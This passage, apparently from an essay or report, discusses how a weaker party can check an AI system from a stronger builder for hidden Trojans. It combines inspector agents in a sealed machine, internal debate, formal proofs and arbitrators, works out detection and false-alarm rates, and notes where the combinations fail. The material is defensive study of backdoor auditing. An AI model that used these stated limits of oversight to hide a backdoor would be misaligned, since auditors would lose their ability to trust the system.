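The interactive proof requires the least expertise but is the least useful against a Trojan. Writing a formal statement is harder than it looks, although the weaker party can practise on small examples and hire mathematicians who don't know the builder's secrets. Borrowing expertise is the most flexible remedy, and the only one that might work against a fault nobody has thought to describe.

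Several of these remedies work better together. A neutral inspector could send its agent into the sealed machine, so the builder would no longer have to trust the inspector to keep secrets. The weaker party could also send its own agent and reject the system if either agent flagged it. If one agent found 60 per cent of Trojans and the other 50 per cent, and their errors were independent, together they would find 80 per cent. The false-alarm rate would also rise, from 10 per cent for each agent to 19 per cent for the pair.

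A debate could also happen inside the machine, with the critic searching the entire training record and releasing only the disputed line. Formal proofs could cover the simple parts of the system, and other methods could remove a Trojan without finding it. Together, these could leave the inspectors more time for the neural network. A jointly built arbitrator could serve as the judge if the weaker party understood enough to help build it.

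Other combinations are less useful than they seem. If the auditor, critic and judge all come from the builder, the weaker party in effect gets only one opinion. Confidentiality also conflicts with publication, so a builder that insists on the sealed machine gives up the help of outside reviewers. The weaker party should probably ask the builder to publish the simple parts and seal only the rest.
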